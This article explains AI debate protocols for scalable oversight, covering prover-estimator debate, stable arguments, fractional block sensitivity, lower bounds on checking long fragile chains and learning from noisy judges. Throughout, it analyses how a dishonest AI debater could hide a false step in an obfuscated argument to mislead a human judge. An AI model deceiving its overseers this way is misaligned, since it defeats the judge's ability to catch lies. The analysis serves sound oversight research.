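Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If she breaks that subclaim down in the same confusing way, his next estimates will be off by at most about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she earns almost nothing and Bob wins.

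In the same way, if Alice writes a program as one enormous, tangled function, Bob can say that it probably doesn't work without having to find every bug. To win, Alice has to provide evidence that it does work, such as a good set of tests.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a Bob who does this well needs only a limited amount more computation than Alice, but the amount in their proof grows with 2 to the power of 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 512 with three subclaims and about a billion with ten. Their method of constructing Bob also needs the right answers, so the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to train one.

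Bob also needs to know roughly what Alice knows. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the protocol, a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes similar debaters and won't work if Alice is a much stronger or very different model.

### Stable arguments

If Bob can win by being unsure, he might use this to defeat an honest Alice. Suppose she has a sound argument with 100 steps that must all hold. Bob says one step is wrong but he doesn't know which, and he gives each a 99% chance of being right. Alice can pick any step and say the figure should be 100%, but this only shows that he was off by one percentage point. She is stuck in the same position as the honest debaters in the physics experiments.

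Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice to make a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, even if the errors tend to occur together.

Bob can win on average against a wrong answer, whether or not Alice's argument for it is stable. But Alice may lose with a right answer if the only argument she can find for it is unstable. This false rejection is safer than accepting a wrong answer, but it doesn't help someone who needs the right one.

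Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but commented that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. The problem had always been telling an honest argument from an obfuscated one that looks just like it. A judge could already avoid accepting obfuscated arguments by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated.

The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The July 2026 version corrects this by using each subclaim's overall probability. Barnes was commenting on the first version, but the correction doesn't solve the problem with long chains. A chain of *n* steps now counts as stable only with ρ equal to *n*, and the reward for honesty shrinks as ρ grows.

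### Objecting that an argument is too fragile

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol that makes this drawback explicit. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the subclaims, and if he is right, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities set by the structure of the argument, so he never has to know which one is false. The debate then continues from that subclaim.

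The measure of sensitivity, called fractional block sensitivity, is the same ρ as in the corrected definition of stability. Each subclaim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. Bob picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, Alice must have made false statements about subclaims whose weights add up to at least 1, so Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking one of them.

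Suppose a claim is true if a majority of the papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. That is a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting it, so ρ is 4, and checking one of those papers at random finds an error at least one time in four. Sixteen independent checks would find an error about 99% of the time.

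If Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single mistake could overturn the majority. Each of the 50 papers then needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. Checking one of the 50 at random might have only a 2% chance of catching a lie, and Bob can't be certain without checking them all.

The extreme case is a chain in which every step must hold. Any step could overturn the conclusion by itself, so every step needs a weight of 1. The sensitivity then equals the number of steps, so a chain of 17 million steps has a sensitivity of 17 million.

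When an argument has several levels, the sensitivities multiply. A conclusion that depends on ten claims, each supported by two thirds of the relevant papers, has a sensitivity of 10 × 4 = 40, which is manageable. With *d* levels, each with sensitivity ρ, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ*ᵈ* chance of reaching a false statement that the judge can check. The number of debates needed to catch a lie reliably is therefore roughly proportional to ρ*ᵈ*.

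This can still take far less work than checking every claim. Suppose an argument has five levels, and every claim rests on 99 others, two thirds of which support it. The full tree has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom, but 4⁵ is only 1,024, so a few thousand debates would almost certainly catch a lie.

Dividing up a fragile chain, however, does not reduce its sensitivity. If Alice splits 1,000 steps into ten parts, each of those into ten smaller parts, and each of those into ten steps, the sensitivity is still 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000.

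The new protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. It works on each individual question instead of on average, and each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does. But an honest Alice still needs to know the answers to her subclaims and have an argument with low enough sensitivity.

### Could a better protocol avoid this cost?

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if human judgement is a black box, meaning that the debaters can learn how people would answer a question but can't inspect how those people decide.

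A chain of 1,000 steps shows why. It could have one sound version and 1,000 flawed versions, each with a different false step. Someone who checks 100 steps will find nothing wrong in the sound version or in 900 of the flawed ones. To be right at least 99% of the time on every version, a checker needs at least 980 checks. This is true even if Bob is honest, helps the judge and can see the whole argument.

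This is compatible with the logarithmic bound, under which a judge needs to read only 27 bits of an argument with 17 million steps, because that bound covers only the judge's work and depends on Bob already knowing where the flaw is. Li and colleagues also count the human judgments that Bob has to consult or predict.

The difference matters because an AI debater can check far more than a person can. If Alice can write out all 17 million steps, Bob could predict a human verdict on each one and challenge a bad step, as in doubly-efficient debate. So debate may still work for a long fragile argument, but only if the argument is short enough for the AI systems to write out and read in full, and human judgments about its steps are very predictable. The guarantees are weakest for long fragile chains that don't meet these conditions. A formal proof doesn't have to meet the second condition because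 Lean, not a person, checks the steps.

Li and colleagues suggest that future protocols might do better if Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, since hers is limited too. Researchers might also relax the assumption that human judgment is a black box, though Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" behind it. Some alternatives require answers with a very regular structure. Chen and colleagues show that a judge can verify a computation with a single adviser and very few checks if the answers the computation relies on follow a simple algebraic formula, but human judgments are unlikely to follow one.

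All of these guarantees also depend on the judge being right about individual steps. In training, a few wrong verdicts could cause many more mistakes. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who don't know how the judge decides and have to learn from the verdicts. They construct problems that debaters could learn after *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but where *k* wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. If *d* is 10, for example, 20 wrong verdicts could lead to about 200 mistakes. These are worst cases, and wrong verdicts may do less harm on real problems. But in ordinary machine learning with some wrong labels, some methods have an error rate that eventually falls to about the share of labels that are wrong. Lechner and colleagues show that this may never happen in debate.

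### Can important arguments be made robust?

The practical value of the newer protocols depends largely on whether people can find robust arguments for the things they most want AI systems to tell them. Researchers disagree about this.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues are fairly optimistic in the prover-estimator paper. They expect that arguments in empirical science and law, which combine many pieces of uncertain evidence, will often have low sensitivity. They also mention the hope that Lean could handle the relevant problems that depend on every detail, such as mathematical proofs, and that debate could handle the rest. Li and colleagues add that people should be suspicious of any argument that relies on many fuzzy judgments and fails if one of them is wrong.

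I would expect this to hold for a question like whether a drug works, where hundreds of studies may bear on the answer.

 

Chen and colleagues think many natural tasks can be made robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless judges, but it doesn't make a long chain robust against a liar. If three people judge each of 1,000 steps and the majority decides each one, there are 3,000 answers, but two wrong answers about the same step are enough to overturn the conclusion. The sensitivity rises from 1,000 to 1,500.

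Adding a second chain of 1,000 steps to the same conclusion doesn't lower the sensitivity either. Two independent chains protect well against accidental errors, but a liar only needs to put one false step in each, and checking one random step in either chain has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Lowering the sensitivity requires spreading the evidence so widely that a false conclusion would need false claims throughout the argument.

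The evidence also has to actually be independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving said in 2025 that they could prove stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence, but they said this before the definition of stability was corrected. They left open how often people can find such evidence in practice, and whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

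Barnes and Christiano were more pessimistic in 2020, arguing that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is small or robust enough. In the 2025 comments, Barnes describes a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation, an example she credits to Christiano. The model may get a sentence's meaning right because of patterns in a vast amount of text, but have no compact argument that would convince anyone else. Barnes says such cases may be relatively rare. She also thinks the honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

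Safety claims may be especially difficult because many are claims that something never happens. "This program has no back door" is false if a single line of code contains one, so one mistake can invalidate a line-by-line argument for it, as in a proof. Testing the program in many ways provides more robust evidence, but only for the weaker claim that back doors are rare or hard to trigger.

Experiments could show how often this is a problem, but few researchers have tried to find out. Irving says that most studies since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes would like experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to test whether those judges reach the right answer very reliably, not just whether they beat a baseline.

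Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, proposes asking whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters, not the judge, can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook author would find natural. Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.
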